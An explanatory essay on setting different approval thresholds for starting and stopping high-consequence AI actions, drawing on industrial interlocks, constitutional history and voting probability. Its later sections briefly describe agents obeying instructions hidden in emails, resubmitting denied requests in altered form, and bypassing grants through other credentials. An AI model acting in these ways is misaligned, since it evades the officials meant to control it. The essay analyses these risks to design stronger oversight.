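# Different Thresholds for Starting and Stopping High-Consequence AI Actions

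## What start thresholds, stop thresholds and defaults are

Some AI actions, such as cutting power to a district or freezing thousands of bank accounts, have consequences so grave that an organisation wants several people to agree before the system acts. Banks already require this for large transfers, as armed forces do for nuclear weapons. The organisation must also decide how many people must agree to stop the system once it is running. If that number differs from the number needed to start it, the rule is asymmetric.

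The calculations use an invented example. Seven officials oversee a government AI system, such as one that freezes accounts suspected of financing terrorism. At least five must approve before the system may act, but any one of the seven may stop it.

### Four decisions

People who speak of "human control" over an AI system often treat four decisions as one: whether an action may start, whether it may continue (and whether anyone must approve it again), whether to stop it, and whether to restart it. If five officials approve a round of account freezes on Monday, it isn't obvious that they have agreed to let the system keep freezing accounts in June. An official who stops the system may have cancelled the approval or only suspended it, and if it is suspended, somebody needs to know who can lift the suspension.

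The *start threshold* is the number of authorised people who must approve an action before it may begin. It is usually written k-of-n, meaning k approvals out of n people with a vote. The *stop threshold* is the number who must agree before a running or approved action halts, and the *restart threshold* is the number who must agree before a halted action resumes. A *holder* is a person or body with a vote on any of these decisions. In the example, the start threshold is 5-of-7 and the stop threshold is 1-of-7. The restart threshold has not been decided yet.

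A threshold also determines how many holders it takes to prevent the outcome. If k of n holders must agree, any n − k + 1 of them can block it by refusing. Any three holders can therefore block a 5-of-7 start (7 − 5 + 1 = 3). Blocking a 1-of-7 stop takes all seven (7 − 1 + 1 = 7), so a 1-of-7 stop is equivalent to requiring unanimous consent to continue.

Suppose seven officials vote five to two to start an action, under a 5-of-7 start threshold and an unrestricted 1-of-7 stop threshold. The vote passes, but either dissenter can halt the action a second later. The action can therefore go ahead if two officials are absent or undecided, but not if even one is a determined opponent. Preventing one official from overriding the five votes requires a rule about when, or for what reasons, an official may stop the action.

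### All to start, any one to stop

Engineers have long built asymmetric rules into machines. LibreTexts' *Permissive and Interlock Circuits*, a textbook chapter, describes burner control in a large furnace. Before the burners light, separate switches must confirm that fuel pressure is neither too high nor too low, that air is flowing from the fan, and that the exhaust damper and access door are in position. Engineers call each condition a permissive and wire the switches in series, so current flows only if every switch is closed (a logical AND). The same circuit handles stopping without added parts, because any single switch that opens will break it (a logical OR).

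A mechanical power press stamps metal between dies and can crush a hand. OSHA's *Mechanical power presses*, the US workplace-safety standard for these machines, covers presses with several operators on two-hand controls. Each operator has a separate pair of buttons, and the press moves only while all the operators hold down both of their buttons. With three operators, it takes six hands to start the press, and lifting any one of them stops it. The standard also requires the motor's start button to be protected against accidental operation, while a momentary touch of the red stop control must halt the press and override every other control. After an interrupted stroke, all the operators must release their buttons before the stroke can resume.

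Some presses have a clutch that, once tripped, stays engaged for a full turn of the crankshaft, so they cannot be stopped mid-stroke. OSHA relies on distance to protect their operators. On a press that can stop mid-stroke, the buttons must be more than 63 inches from the dies for every second the press needs to stop, so a press that stops in 0.3 seconds needs 18.9 inches. With a full-revolution clutch, the distance depends instead on the longest time the dies may take to close after the trip. If such a press turns once a second and its clutch has a single engaging point, that time is one and a half turns, which gives 94.5 inches. Where a stop cannot work in time, the protection has to be in place at the start, and the same will hold for any AI action that finishes before a person can react.

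The EU's Machinery Regulation separates starting and stopping decisions in more general terms. It replaces the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to the equipment maker ABB. In the EUR-Lex text, the stop control has priority over the start controls. If a machine has several control positions, using one locks out the others, except for their stop controls and emergency stops. Releasing an emergency stop permits a restart but does not trigger one. However, a machine in automatic mode may restart without intervention, provided that this creates no hazard, and this exception matters for autonomous systems.

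### Safety, liveness and the default

The two thresholds balance what computer scientists call *safety* and *liveness*. The terms go back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), which deals with programs that run several processes at once. Earlier methods proved that a program would finish and that, if it did, its result would be right. Few multiprocess programs are supposed to finish, so Lamport needed broader notions. Lamport later described safety as what the program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

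A high start threshold and a low stop threshold both serve safety, in the sense of preventing forbidden acts. A system that never runs is safe in this sense, and the drawbacks of the asymmetric rule all fall on liveness, the requirement that the system eventually does what it should. A forbidden act happens at a definite moment and can't be undone, whereas a service that has not yet arrived may still arrive, unless it has a deadline. After a week's halt, a system can still meet the requirement that a pension be paid eventually, but if the pension was due by Friday and Friday has passed, that failure is as permanent as a forbidden act.

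Thresholds determine what happens when a valid instruction arrives. The *default* is what the system does when none arrives, because the power has failed, a communications link has dropped or nobody can reach the officials. There are three main kinds of default.

- A *fail-safe* default moves the system to its least harmful state, often by stopping. Air brakes on trains work this way: air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst line puts them on.
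- A *fail-deadly* default carries out the action when its controllers lose control or contact. Some nuclear command schemes have used it, requiring regular proof that no enemy strike has occurred in order to hold back a launch.
- A *fail-operational* default keeps an essential service running after a fault, perhaps at reduced capacity. Some aircraft systems do this with three identical units, so that the other two can carry on when one goes wrong.

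The default can undo the thresholds. Suppose somebody cuts the line between the seven officials and their system. If the system is fail-safe, the person with the wire cutters has just exercised a stop without being a holder. If it keeps running, the same person has disabled seven stop buttons at once. (An approval that lapses unless the holders renew it is one way of choosing between these in advance.)

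### Getting into a war and out of it

The political form of the idea is older than the electrical one. On 17 August 1787, the convention drafting the US Constitution in Philadelphia reached a clause giving the legislature the power "to make war". James Madison, a delegate, recorded the exchange in *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*. Charles Pinckney thought the full legislature too slow and preferred the Senate. He also found it odd that one authority should make war and another peace. Pierce Butler preferred the President. Madison and Elbridge Gerry moved to replace "make" with "declare", which left the President free to repel a sudden attack.

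Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut then said, "It shd. be more easy to get out of war, than into it." He added that war takes a simple and open declaration, while peace takes intricate and secret negotiation. George Mason agreed that the rules should hinder war and make peace easier. The change to "declare" passed by eight states to one. Connecticut had first voted against it, but switched after Rufus King remarked that "make" war might be read as "conduct" it, which was the executive's job. So the delegates also separated the decision to start a war from the conduct of it.

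Their vote made it harder to start a war, but they had more trouble deciding how to end one. By September the draft required two thirds of the senators present to approve any treaty. On the 7th, according to the notes reproduced in Teaching American History's *Friday, September 7*, Madison's motion to exempt peace treaties passed without opposition. He then proposed letting two thirds of the Senate make peace without the President, arguing that a President would gain so much power from a war that he might be tempted to obstruct its end. That motion failed, three states to eight. Gerry wanted peace treaties to require a larger vote than other treaties because he thought they put a country's dearest interests at stake.

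The exemption lasted one day. In the debate of 8 September, which Teaching American History's *CC Day 82* reprints, James Wilson warned that a two-thirds rule would let a minority prolong a war against the majority's wishes. Gouverneur Morris predicted that a majority barred from making peace would end the war anyway, by refusing to pay for it. The convention still struck out the exemption, eight to three. Under the finished Constitution, an ordinary vote of Congress declares war, but a peace treaty needs the President and two thirds of the senators present. Ellsworth can therefore be cited for the principle, but not as evidence that the convention adopted it. The delegates who heard him made it formally harder to end a war than to start one, largely because they feared what a small group might give away in a peace treaty.

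### The argument and its two assumptions

The case for asymmetry uses three more terms. A *wrongful start* is the start of an action that should not have begun. A *wrongful stop* is a halt, by mistake or by sabotage, of an action that should have continued. A *missed stop* is a failure to halt an action that should have been halted. If a wrongful start cannot be undone and a wrongful stop can, officials who are unsure should make starting harder than stopping, because a wrongful stop only delays the action until it restarts, while whatever a wrongful start destroys is lost for good. This argument depends on which mistake can be corrected, and how often each mistake occurs under a given threshold is a separate calculation.

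It assumes, first, that stopping leads to a safe state, which machine designers do not take for granted. The regulation on EUR-Lex requires an emergency stop to halt the hazardous process without creating additional risks, and it exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk. Many government functions seem more like the exempt machines than like the press. If an AI system dispatches ambulances, halting it leaves callers waiting, and restarting it later does not help a patient who needed an ambulance in the meantime. Ellsworth's own remark about negotiation supports this point, since a country at war cannot reach peace by ceasing to act.

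The argument also assumes that the people who can stop an action are not hostile. This mostly holds on a factory floor, where an operator gains little by stopping a machine. The EU rules do require control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts, but only those that lead to a hazardous situation, and a stopped machine seldom counts as one. An adversary may, however, want a government function to stop. Madison recorded that on the day Ellsworth spoke in 1787, Gerry objected that as few as eight senators might come to hold the power of peace, and that an enemy could corrupt the Senate more easily than the whole legislature. With a stop threshold of one, the enemy needs only one official. This is the *saboteur's veto*, the power of one hostile, coerced or self-interested party to block an action by using or faking a stop.

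Raising the start threshold also gives a small group a veto, though a slower one. When Madison proposed that two thirds of the senators should form a quorum, Morris replied that one man could then break up the quorum. In the seven-official example, three officials could block a start just by staying away from the meeting.

### Seizures of power

The thresholds matter most where the danger lies in the people giving the orders. Someone who wants to seize a state unlawfully has traditionally needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems do that work, those refusals disappear, and a few people with authority over the systems could attempt what once took thousands. This argument is based on how governments work, not on a recorded case.

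A start threshold restores some of the power to refuse. In the example, conspirators need five of the seven people to start the function, and either of the other two can still stop it. To keep it running, the conspirators need all seven people or a way around the other two's power to stop it, such as dismissing them, locking them out of the system or restarting the function after every halt. The vote thresholds are therefore only as effective as the mechanism and restart rule that enforce them.

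The convention faced the same problem when discussing federal help against a rebellion inside a state. The draft let the national government step in when the state's legislature asked. Ellsworth suggested that the state's executive might ask instead, and Morris answered that the executive might be leading the rebellion. Madison's worry about a President who profits from war raises a similar concern about stopping, since whoever gains from an action should not be the only one able to end it. Having seven holders does not help if one person appoints them all and can replace them overnight, because five approvals from that group amount to one person's approval.

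An easy stop can also help conspirators. If a system protects the public from them, for example by watching for tampering with election results, they will want it off when they act. Under a 1-of-7 rule, they need only one accomplice among the seven people who can stop it.

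## How thresholds trade wrongful starts against wrongful stops

In the seven-official example, an enemy needs five accomplices to start the system but only one to stop it. How much that difference matters depends on how likely each official is to be an accomplice. The same arithmetic, with other inputs, gives the chance that honest officials miss a fault or halt the system by mistake.

### The probability that at least k of n act

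Suppose each of n holders acts with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that at least k of them act is

P = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for every j from k to n.

Here j is the number of holders who act, pʲ is the probability that a particular group of j holders all act, and (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ is the probability that nobody else does. C(n, j) is the number of groups of that size, n!/(j!(n − j)!), which for five people out of seven is 21. Σ adds the results for every j from k to n, because six or seven approvals also meet a threshold of five.

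Let p be 0.05, an invented figure for the chance that an enemy controls a given official through a bribe, a threat or a stolen password. The chance of controlling exactly five is 21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95², and adding the cases of six and seven gives 0.0006%, or six in a million. The chance of controlling at least one is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30.2%. Under these rules an enemy is therefore about 50,000 times as likely to be able to stop the system as to start it. Raising the stop threshold to 2-of-7 reduces the 30.2% to 4.4%, and 3-of-7 reduces it to 0.38%. (The last figure is also the chance that an enemy can block a 5-of-7 start, which takes three refusals.)

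Requiring more votes to stop also makes honest officials more likely to leave a faulty system running. Suppose each official independently has a 0.6 probability of noticing a real fault, and votes to stop if they do. At 1-of-7, the system keeps running only if all seven overlook the fault, which has a probability of 0.4⁷, or 0.16%. The chance of a missed stop rises to 1.9% at 2-of-7 and 9.6% at 3-of-7. If stopping took five votes, as starting does, the officials would fail to stop the system in 58% of cases with a real fault.

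Officials vote once on whether to start the system but can vote to stop it every day it runs, so a mistaken stop becomes more likely over time. Suppose each official has a 1% chance per day of voting to stop by mistake. Over 30 days, seven officials have 210 chances to make this mistake, and the probability that none of them does is 0.99²¹⁰, or 12%. Under a 1-of-7 rule, the probability of a mistaken halt within 30 days is therefore 88%, and the first one occurs after about 15 days on average. If a halt takes two votes on the same day, the probability is 0.2% per day and 5.9% over 30 days, but it still reaches 52% over a year.

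The 5.9% chance of a mistaken halt at 2-of-7 assumes that stop votes combine only if they are cast on the same day. If each vote stays valid for the whole 30 days, so that a vote on the 3rd can combine with one on the 20th, the chance rises to 58%. A short window can delay or prevent a justified halt, because two officials may notice the same real fault on different days. An organisation that chooses a stop threshold above one also has to decide how long a stop vote counts.

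### Shutdown voting in industry

Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for refineries and chemical plants face the same trade-off. A pressure sensor can fail to signal when the pressure is too high, or signal when nothing is wrong. A channel is a sensor with its wiring, and a trip is an emergency shutdown. In a 2oo3 ("two out of three") design, two of three channels must signal before the plant trips. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the plant fails to trip when it should, which corresponds to a missed stop. The *spurious trip rate* is the number of false trips per year, which corresponds to wrongful stops.

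*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the example of two valves in series in a pipeline. Closing either valve stops the flow, so the flow continues only while both stay open. Ye's general rule is the same as the blocking rule for officials, with channels in place of holders. Lundteigen and Rausand's teaching slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, describe the consequence as "the more safe, the more prone to spurious activations".

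The refining magazine PTQ (2024) compares four designs using simplified formulas intended only to illustrate the differences, not for real design work. In the table, λ is the rate at which a channel silently loses the ability to signal (0.02 per year), s is the rate at which it signals falsely (0.01 per year), and T is the time between tests (one year).

| Design | Failure on demand | Result | False trips per year | Result |
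|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λT/2 | 0.01 | s | 0.01 |
| 1oo2 | (λT)²/3 | 0.00013 | 2s | 0.02 |
| 2oo2 | λT | 0.02 | 2s²/(3s + 2/T) | 0.0001 |
| 2oo3 | (λT)² | 0.0004 | 6s²/(5s + 2/T) | 0.0003 |

The middle columns depend on how long a failed channel goes unnoticed. A channel that fails silently stays failed until the next test, on average for half the interval, so its average probability of being failed is λT/2. A 1oo2 design fails only if both channels have failed, and averaging that probability over the interval gives (λT)²/3. A 2oo2 design fails if either channel has failed, so its risk is twice that of a single channel, or λT. A 2oo3 design fails if any two channels have failed, and there are three such pairs, so its risk is three times that of a 1oo2 design, or (λT)².

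Compared with a single channel, a 1oo2 design makes the plant about 75 times less likely to fail on demand but doubles the false trips. A 2oo2 design makes false trips about a hundred times rarer but failures on demand twice as likely. The 2oo3 design beats the single channel on both measures because it adds channels as well as changing the threshold. With the number of channels fixed, changing the threshold improves one measure only by worsening the other. The same holds for officials, except that each additional official is also another person an enemy can bribe.

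A false trip normally leaves the plant in a safe state but interrupts production. According to Ye, it also harms safety, because operators lose trust in a shutdown system that keeps tripping and may bypass it, and because each restart is an opportunity for human error. Some false trips are dangerous in themselves, and Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of an airbag that inflates while the car is moving. If a government system halted every fifteen days for no reason, its staff would probably be tempted to disconnect the stop button, which would leave them worse off than they would be under a 2-of-7 rule.

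### Errors with a shared cause

The formula for k of n assumes that holders err independently, which seven officials in one government rarely do. They may read the same dashboard, owe their jobs to the same minister and log in through the same network. Engineers account for this with the beta factor (β), the fraction of failures whose cause affects every channel at once. In Ye's formula, the risk of failure on demand for a 1oo2 design becomes ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2. With the magazine's failure rates and a β of 0.1, the risk rises from 0.00013 to 0.0011 for a 1oo2 design and from 0.0004 to 0.0013 for a 2oo3 design. Including shared causes makes the two risks nearly equal, where before they differed by a factor of three. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) shows the same pattern in fuller formulas from an international safety standard. The part due to independent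 failures has a coefficient three times as large for 2oo3 as for 1oo2, while the part due to shared causes is identical.

The same method applies to the officials. Each official could be compromised, overlook a fault or vote to stop by mistake. Suppose a tenth of the chance of each failure comes from a cause that affects all seven officials together. In each cell below, the first figure is for independent failures and the second includes the shared cause.

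| | 1-of-7 | 2-of-7 | 3-of-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteurs can stop the system | 30.2% → 27.9% | 4.4% → 4.1% | 0.38% → 0.78% |
| Officials miss a real fault | 0.16% → 4.1% | 1.9% → 5.0% | 9.6% → 10.0% |
| Mistaken halt within 30 days | 88% → 85% | 5.9% → 7.6% | 0.10% → 3.0% |

The start threshold weakens the most. The chance that an enemy controls five approvers rises more than 800-fold, from 0.0006% to 0.5%, because one stolen master password can now give the enemy control that would otherwise take five separate bribes. High thresholds protect against wrongful starts because many separate failures are unlikely to happen together, and a shared cause removes that protection.

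When officials all rely on the same information, a 1-of-7 stop also loses most of its advantage in catching faults, because a frozen dashboard can hide a fault from everyone. Moving from 1-of-7 to 2-of-7 then raises missed stops only from 4.1% to 5.0% and still makes mistaken halts much rarer, although the officials would gain more from a second source of information than from requiring a second vote.

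The shared fraction can differ between the two kinds of error. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that a stuck actuator can prevent a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early. False alarms have other shared causes, such as sunlight that sets off flame detectors. Similarly, a forged intelligence warning might mislead all seven officials on the same morning.

### Hierarchies, polyarchies and committees

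The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as well as on these probabilities. The economists Sah and Stiglitz study this problem for organisations that choose projects in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and Sah and Stiglitz ask how an organisation's structure combines those errors. They compare a *hierarchy*, in which a project needs approval at every level, with a *polyarchy*, in which any one unit can approve it.

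Suppose two officials independently approve a good action with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. A hierarchy, in which both must approve, accepts 64% of good actions and 4% of bad ones. A polyarchy, in which either can approve alone, accepts 96% of good actions and 36% of bad ones. A 1-of-7 stop rule is a polyarchy, and a 5-of-7 start rule is close to a hierarchy.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to committees of any size and threshold, using the binomial formula above. With seven officials of the same ability, a simple majority (4-of-7) accepts 3.3% of bad actions and rejects 3.3% of good ones. At 5-of-7, the committee accepts only 0.47% of bad actions but rejects 14.8% of good ones, and at 6-of-7 it rejects 42% of good ones. These figures are for a single vote. If the sponsors of a bad action may resubmit it 100 times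 and the officials judge it afresh each time, a 5-of-7 committee approves it at least once with probability 37%.

They find that the best threshold depends on the ratio of two quantities. The first is the share of proposals that are bad times the loss from accepting one, and the second is the share that are good times the gain from accepting one. If this ratio is 1 and officials are equally prone to both errors, a simple majority is best. A higher ratio calls for a higher threshold. When both errors are equally likely, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as officials become more accurate. Giving officials better information can therefore substitute for requiring more approvals.

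A formula in Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, gives the threshold directly. For n equally able officials who are each right with probability p, the share of votes needed to start is

½ × [1 + ln R / (n × ln(p/(1 − p)))],

where R is the ratio just described and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose good and bad proposals are equally common and a wrongful start costs ten times as much as a wrongful refusal, so that R is 10. With p = 0.8 and n = 7, the share is 0.62, or 4.3 votes, which means five officials must approve. The 5-of-7 rule is in fact the best one for any R between 4 and 64. Each further vote in the threshold corresponds to a sixteenfold increase in R, so estimates of the stakes can be rough without changing the answer much. If R exceeds 16,384, even seven approvals are not enough evidence, and the organisation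 should not take the action at all.

The theorem also covers officials of unequal ability. Each vote should carry a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the official's probability of being right. The vote of an official who is right 90% of the time should count about 1.6 times as much as that of one who is right 80% of the time.

### How many votes should a stop need?

Nitzan and Paroush assume that an official is equally accurate whichever answer is correct. This assumption does not fit stopping decisions, because the officials in the example miss 40% of real faults but raise a false alarm on only 1% of days. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) restates and proves a 1997 result by Ben-Yashar and Nitzan that allows the two error rates to differ. If all officials have the same two error rates, the best rule is still a threshold, and its level depends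 on those rates, how common faults are and how bad each kind of error is.

In the example, a single stop vote from the seven officials is evidence against a fault, by about four to one. When there is a real fault, usually about four officials notice it, so exactly one votes to stop only 1.7% of the time. On a day without a fault, exactly one votes to stop 6.6% of the time. Exactly two stop votes are evidence for a fault, by 39 to one.

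If a fault occurs on one day in a thousand, a 1-of-7 rule is the best choice only when a missed stop is more than about 3,800 times as bad as a wrongful one. If a missed stop is between 26 and 3,800 times as bad, 2-of-7 is better. If it is less than 26 times as bad, the threshold should be three or more. A ratio above 3,800 is plausible for an action that could kill people, when a wrongful stop loses an afternoon's work. It is much less plausible for frozen bank accounts, or where the stop itself does harm.

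This calculation assumes that all seven officials are watching the system that day. If six are asleep, their silence is not evidence against a fault, and a vote to stop from the one on duty is 60 times as likely when there is a fault as when there is none. Stopping on that single vote is then worthwhile if a missed stop is more than about 17 times as harmful as a wrongful one. The case for a 1-of-7 stop is much stronger when the officials take turns on watch, or watch different parts of the system, than when they all look at the same screen.

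All these models also assume that members want the same outcome and vote as they believe. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that voting this way is not always rational, even for people with identical aims. A saboteur violates the first assumption, because a hostile vote is not a random error and will probably come when a halt would do the most damage.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups in which any member can act alone for the common good. Each member estimates the value of an action with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic member therefore decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that member is likely to be. This is the *unilateralist's curse*, and it can arise even when every member has good motives and unbiased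 judgment.

In their model, if each of N people has a chance F of correctly judging a harmful action to be harmful, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − Fᴺ. Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly favouring the action. The chance that somebody takes it is about 50% with four people and 70% with seven. If at least five of the seven must approve before the action can start, the chance that it starts is 0.16%.

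The curse also applies when each member of a group can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues call these cases "formally equivalent to the original unilateralist curse", except that the most pessimistic member now decides instead of the most optimistic. If the action is worth +1 and any of the seven officials can stop it, there is a 70% chance that at least one will, even though all of them mean well. Their main real example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. National interest explains some vetoes, but others may come from honest disagreement. For instance, the United States said it vetoed a 2011 resolution on Israeli settlements because the resolution would impede peace talks.

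One of their remedies is a majority vote, which comes close to the best possible result in their five-person model. It would work less well for stopping the system in the example, because their model assumes each person is equally likely to make either kind of error. The seven officials miss real faults far more often than they see faults that aren't there, and requiring 4 of 7 votes to stop would miss 29% of real faults.

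Another remedy keeps the 1-of-7 rule but changes how officials use it. Before stopping an action, each official should suppose that all the others favour continuing, and ask whether stopping still looks right. In the model, this means requiring a margin before stopping, which is one standard deviation for a group of four. If all seven officials applied that margin, the chance of wrongly stopping an action worth +1 would fall from 70% to 15%, while the chance that nobody stops an action worth −1 would rise from almost zero to 0.8%. That seems worthwhile, but it relies on self-restraint from the people whose judgment is in doubt, and it will not restrain a saboteur.

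Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is milder when somebody can undo the act. This supports making a system easy to stop when it can be restarted without much loss.

Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history does not clearly support deferring to the group. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US study of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought a leak would do no good. But Bostrom and colleagues add that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on their concession. For a stop rule, much depends on why the lone official disagrees. The model assumes that everyone's estimate is equally good, so an outlier is probably wrong. But if one official has read the log that records the fault and the other six have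 not, only that official knows about the fault.

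## Requiring many approvers to start an action

The calculations so far assume that the action is fixed and consider only how many officials approve it. With an AI system, the action may still be changing when they vote. Five officials might approve a plan on Monday to freeze the accounts of a suspected terrorist network, and the system might not identify those accounts until Tuesday. All five votes would be valid, but the officials would have approved the operation without knowing which accounts it would freeze.

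### From proposal to execution

Suppose the system proposes freezing the accounts of a charity suspected of passing money to a terrorist group. The proposal gives the purpose, the evidence and the expected effects, but it doesn't yet specify exactly what will be done. Somebody has to specify every detail of the operation before anyone votes: the 40 account numbers, the banks that hold them, the start time and the 30-day limit. Otherwise, whoever fills in a missing detail after the vote makes part of the decision alone.

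Each official then reviews this operation and writes down a judgment before seeing anyone else's, because officials who copy the first reviewer don't add independent judgments. They also need some evidence from outside the AI system, since a system that has picked the wrong accounts will probably describe them wrongly too.

The officials vote on that exact version. Software can identify it by a fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the contents and changes if anyone alters a single account number. Five approvals produce an authorisation that covers only this operation, expires after a set time and works once. When the system tries to act, a separate program compares the operation with the approved version and checks that the authorisation is still valid. If anything differs, the program blocks the operation and the proposal goes back to the officials.

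*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies the later steps for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. It distinguishes an intent from a candidate, which is one concrete operation with every value specified. A candidate passes only if it stays within the limits of the intent, two sets of rules both allow it, and all required evidence is valid. The first set is fixed for the decision. Operators can change the second, but only to add restrictions to the first. Evidence that is missing, expired, contradictory or of unknown status counts as a refusal. In the example, the five approvals would be part of the required evidence.

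Passing these checks produces a record of the decision and its conditions. The agent still needs an *execution grant*, which is permission to carry out that one candidate once, and a separate step can then issue it. The agent redeems the grant when it acts, and the software checks the conditions again at that point. For example, if a grant is issued on Tuesday and a court clears one of the account holders on Wednesday, an attempt to use the grant on Thursday should fail.

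The single-use rule has to hold even if several copies of an agent present the same grant at once. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials of 32 simultaneous attempts, and exactly one attempt succeeded in each trial. Their test program handled one kind of financial transfer, and they claim only that it shows the specification can run. They also acknowledge that the intent on file may not be what the officials meant, that the evidence may be false, and that the agent may have another route to the same effect, such as a password to the bank's own system, which would let it act without a grant.

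### Why approval of an intention is not enough

An agent takes many steps between receiving an instruction and carrying out an operation, and other people can influence those steps. For example, an agent that reads email to gather evidence may follow instructions hidden in a message, using authority its users gave it for something else. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat this attack as a way to bypass authorisation. They argue that software should decide whether an agent may act each time it uses a tool, instead of trusting it broadly at the start of a task.

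Even when each operation is checked separately, many permitted operations can add up to something nobody approved. For example, freezing one supplier's account may be reasonable, but freezing 300 in a week could close a hospital. Surapani and colleagues name limits on such totals as one of the field's two main unsolved problems. As well as voting on each operation, the officials could vote on a limit for the total, such as 50 accounts a week.

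Narrow approvals also require officials to vote more often. They can probably treat a fixed list of 40 accounts as one operation, but a system that finds new accounts every day would need a new vote every day. The officials can either vote each time or approve a class of future operations in advance, which again means approving an intention. How well people review a steady stream of requests therefore matters a great deal.

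### How carefully people review AI agents

The best evidence comes from software developers, whose coding agents often ask permission before changing a file or running a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them, or 36%. In 80 cases, users had switched on a mode that approves everything, since the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, some of them among the 80, the prompt did not show users what they were approving. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. The paper covers only reported problems, so it shows how review can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

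*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines 16,895 human reviews of code that AI agents submitted to public software projects. It concentrates on the 400 people who reviewed at least ten submissions each and who wrote 11,429 (68%) of the reviews. It compares each person's early approval rate with their later one, and reports that approval rose and scrutiny declined. Rising approval alone would be weak evidence of carelessness, because the agents may have improved or the reviewers may have learned which submissions to trust. Declining scrutiny is stronger evidence, although a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent may also check less.

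In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), some software practitioners said they clicked through familiar prompts and gave up on review when they were tired, overloaded or short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than trust. An organisation that loosens its start threshold because "the officials always approve anyway" may be mistaking approvals from tired reviewers for evidence that the actions are safe.

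*Let the Agent Do It?* also points out that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies a request. The next request may differ by one detail and have the same result. The previous section showed how repeated submissions wear down a 5-of-7 committee, and an agent can resubmit much faster than a person. An approval should cover only the exact operation, but a refusal needs to cover its purpose, so that officials don't have to keep refusing new versions of the same request.

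Developers usually review requests alone, and most of those requests have low stakes. Seven officials deciding whether to freeze accounts would presumably review each request more carefully, at least at first. That care depends on requests being rare, so an organisation that sends every minor operation to a 5-of-7 vote will probably get worse review of the major ones.

### When reviewers rely on one another

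Adding reviewers can make each of them less careful. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had led to calls for more guards. A guard who knows that others are watching may watch less closely, which Sagan called social shirking. He gave two other reasons why extra guards can make a site less secure. They can introduce a fault that disables the whole force, for example if one of them works for the attackers, and people who feel well protected may take more risks.

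*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) describes and criticises a model Sagan used to illustrate shirking. In the model, one guard alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so with six guards, none is effective. Bunn finds it more plausible that each additional guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion. The table shows the chance that at least one guard is effective under Sagan's assumption and two of Bunn's.

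| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 7 | 0% | 90% | 99.6% |

The right number of guards is two in the first column, about five in the second and at least seven in the third. Bunn objects that no public data show how strong shirking is, and that larger forces also have advantages, such as enough people to keep two together at every critical post. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as its guard force grew. Shirking made the system inefficient and worsened the effect of faults that disable all the guards together, but the simulation did not measure shirking among real guards, so the data Bunn wanted are still missing from this study.

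Shirking does more damage in a vote than in this model of guards, where one alert guard is enough. Under a 5-of-7 rule, an official who finds a flaw but persuades nobody is outvoted. Suppose that relying on one another lowers each official's chance of rejecting a bad action from 80% to 60%. The share of bad actions that pass then rises from 0.47% to 9.6%, which is close to the 10.4% that would pass a simple majority vote of three officials who each kept the 80% chance.

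Bunn suggests measuring the effect through exercises, designed by people outside the guard force, in which mock attackers test the guards. An organisation could do the same for approvals by mixing deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones the officials approve. The officials must not know which proposals are tests, because people are less likely to shirk when they know they are being tested.

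### Voting against one's own evidence

Even a careful reviewer may vote against their own findings. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows how this can happen on a jury that must be unanimous to convict. One juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict. A juror with doubts may therefore think, "If my vote matters, everyone else has seen evidence of guilt, so I am probably wrong," and vote to convict. But the others may have reasoned the same way, in which case their votes are weaker evidence of guilt than they seem.

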